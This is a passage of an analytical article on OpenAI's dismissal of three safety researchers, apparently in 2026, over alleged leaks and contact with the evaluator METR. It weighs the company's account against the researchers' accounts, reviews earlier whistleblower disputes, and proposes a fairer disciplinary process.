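| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and never removed it, though she had asked. She opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He was working on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning readable, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

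OpenAI has not confirmed any of these reasons. It told Forlini that it had found a number of violations, but did not link them to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. It has also claimed a breach of trust that goes beyond what the three disclosed.

The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, because OpenAI's complaint is partly about procedure. A researcher could stay within his job, share nothing he considered confidential, and still break a rule by using a private app that deletes messages. The dispute would then be about whether that breach deserves dismissal, and whether OpenAI had made the rule clear to people whose work was talking to outsiders.

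OpenAI's case is much stronger if the chats contained design details, but nobody outside the dispute has seen the chats. Because the messages were set to disappear, both sides may be unable to prove what the researchers did or didn't send. Using disappearing messages is weak evidence of guilt, since people who work on security often do so by habit. By the end of October, OpenAI had not said publicly which policy the three broke or whom the breach put at risk.

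In OpenAI's favor, many of its employees had criticized it openly that month, and it would have been odd to punish dissent by dismissing only these three. On the other hand, two of the three say OpenAI gave them reasons that concern contact with safety groups, and the reason given to Wang has nothing to do with a leak. Colleagues could easily see an inquiry that started with a leaked design and ended with an old email permission as a search for a pretext, though any thorough search of someone's accounts might turn up something similar. OpenAI probably did believe that the three had broken its rules. But it has not disclosed how it has treated similar cases, so it is unclear whether it would have dismissed a less critical employee for the same breach.

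### Earlier disputes

Staff judged the dismissals in light of how OpenAI had treated departing employees. The company had asked them to promise never to disparage it, and the agreement also barred them from mentioning that they had signed it. Daniel Kokotajlo risked his equity in 2024 by refusing to sign.

The open letter that Kokotajlo and 12 others signed that June, known as "A Right to Warn", asked AI companies for four commitments:

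- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- to let staff raise such concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization
- to support a culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

The last of these is the most contested, since a company cannot easily keep secrets if each employee decides when the other routes have failed. The signatories partly accepted this, agreeing that staff should use an anonymous process first once an adequate one exists. METR is close to the kind of independent organization they had in mind. By Korbak's account, OpenAI brought in METR and dismissed the employee who was its main contact for the way he spoke to METR.

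At least two years before the dismissals, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He says he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also says OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he had not sent the board a memo about weak security, but he is the only source for that conversation.

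In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

A company with hundreds of outspoken employees will sometimes have good reason to dismiss one, and criticizing management should not protect anyone who leaks. OpenAI may have been right in all three cases. But staff cannot see the company's files, so each time they had to choose between its word and a former colleague's.

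### When a secret is also a warning

OpenAI has good reasons to guard its secrets. A few weeks before the dismissals, police arrested one of its engineers, a Saudi national, on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. Keeping model weights secret also serves safety directly.

The Astra article is a harder case. Staff and the public have an interest in knowing when a company adopts a design that makes its models harder to monitor. But competitors also learn from the article that the design works, and some of them may copy it. The researchers wanted the whole industry to keep AI reasoning readable, and a leak like this could have set that back. So it is unclear whether a person who cared about safety would have leaked it.

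A leak about safety will also nearly always lead investigators to safety staff, because those staff know the subject, have complained about it before, and talk to outsiders. If the leak had been about chip contracts, OpenAI would have questioned other people. A security team can therefore follow the evidence in good faith and still end up mostly investigating the company's internal critics.

OpenAI could narrow the conflict by separating technical details from facts about conduct in its confidentiality rules. Competitors could benefit from knowing how a model works, but they would gain almost nothing from learning that a team skipped a test or that executives set aside a warning. Those facts would be very useful to a board or a regulator. A single rule about "sensitive information" does not distinguish between the two, so an employee cannot be sure whether she may report a skipped test. Some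 laws protect her if she reports it to a government agency, but an evaluator such as METR is not one.

Staff can become more cautious without believing the three researchers. Suppose a researcher has something awkward to tell an outside evaluator. She values telling it at 5 units and keeping her job at 100, so she will speak if she puts the chance of dismissal below 5%. She mostly believes OpenAI and sees only a 20% chance that it dismissed her colleagues for talking to outsiders. If it did, she thinks she has a 30% chance of being dismissed too. Her overall risk is 6%, so she keeps quiet. If OpenAI gave her evidence that lowered the 20% to 10%, the risk would be 3% and she would speak.

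OpenAI's public statements can't show whether it dismissed the three researchers for leaking or to get rid of critics, because it would have announced a breach of trust in either case.

### The resignation at Anthropic

In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gaming with our lives". *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several colleagues still at Anthropic then publicly endorsed his concerns. People rarely do that if they expect to lose their jobs over it, which suggests that Anthropic's norms favor speaking up, at least about large questions.

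The contrast between Anthropic and OpenAI is only partly fair. Coxon left by choice, so Anthropic never had to decide whether to dismiss him. He complained that companies are racing toward more powerful models, which he could do without revealing confidential information. OpenAI's staff voiced similar opinions just as freely, and Wang had posted in support of his warning. Nobody knows how Anthropic would treat an employee it suspected of giving an outside evaluator details of an unreleased model.

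Researchers at both companies can be outspoken partly because they are so hard to replace. Curi describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after. She also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called off a further $25 million donation to a group that campaigns for the AI industry, which some researchers had attacked in public. A program manager such as Wang, like most of the engineers who run safety tests, has much less of this protection than a famous scientist. So even where star researchers dissent openly, many of the staff below them may stay silent.

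### Since October

On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. According to Constantin, they also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They requested answers by November 13, but members of the minority party cannot compel answers on their own.

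No lawsuit by the researchers appears to have become public by early December. The Federal Trade Commission had opened a broad investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic before the dismissals, according to a September 30 Washington Post report. The investigation's scope is unclear and may not include how the companies treat staff.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to limit what outside auditors can see. OpenAI replied that it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors. Koch and his co-writers point out that Altman had called "employee-like access" for evaluators a great idea on September 12, less than three weeks before the dismissals. OpenAI could want evaluators inside the company and still object to private chats with them, so the timing does not prove hypocrisy. But Altman's support for such access makes clear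 rules more urgent, because many more employees will be in Korbak's position once evaluators work inside the company.

Staff have continued to voice concerns since the dismissals. In late November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic about whether the newest models are safe to release, and reported employees' fears that executives would put profit first. Speaking anonymously to a reporter is harder to trace than speaking to METR, but it does less to protect secrets. If the dismissals have moved some conversations from evaluators to journalists, OpenAI's information is now less safe. OpenAI employees were already talking to the press before October, so there is no evidence yet of such a shift.

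### What a fair process would need

Tyler's research found that fair procedures do the most to make employees accept rules as legitimate. This suggests that OpenAI's staff would have been more likely to accept its rules if the company had found the same Signal chats through a fairer process.

When Korbak became METR's contact, he would have received a page of rules stating what he could discuss, what needed approval, and which channel to use. OpenAI would have been able to read that channel later. Using a chat with disappearing messages would then have clearly broken the rules, and colleagues would have recognized that.

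OpenAI would have suspended him on full pay and cut off his access the afternoon it found the chats. This protects secrets as well as dismissal does and leaves time for an investigation. An outside lawyer, not the security team, would have examined his phone and passed on only messages that contained company information. Personal phones can also hold messages to a regulator, a journalist or a lawyer, which staff may never send if they expect their employer to read them.

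OpenAI would then have put the accusation in writing. Korbak says the company gave him its reason only verbally, before a security guard took his badge and walked him out. With a written accusation, he could have replied to each point and asked METR to confirm what he had told it. Someone he had not criticized would have made the decision. The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, among other bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A member of that committee with no job at the company could have read the chats, compared the penalty with those in earlier cases, and told staff whether the evidence supported it, without revealing any secrets.

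Wang's case should be treated differently. If her account of the email is true, she made a mistake, reported it at once, and had already asked OpenAI to remove the access that made it possible. Under FAA rules, pilots who promptly report an inadvertent violation normally avoid a penalty. If OpenAI dismissed her for the mistake, the next employee who opens the wrong inbox has a strong reason not to report it. If OpenAI has evidence that she acted deliberately, an independent reviewer could have confirmed that.

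OpenAI could fairly object that publishing details about former employees would expose secrets, invite a lawsuit or harm the people concerned. That explains its public silence, but it is not a reason to do without a reviewer. A better objection is that a reviewer chosen by the company may side with it, and some staff would distrust any result. If the researchers helped choose the reviewer, a finding against them would be harder to reject.

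The process would also weaken a leak investigation somewhat by giving every suspect several weeks to answer, though little more could leak in that time because their access would already be cut off. The larger drawback for OpenAI's leaders is that the same rules would have to cover them, including any executive who briefs a reporter about an unreleased model.
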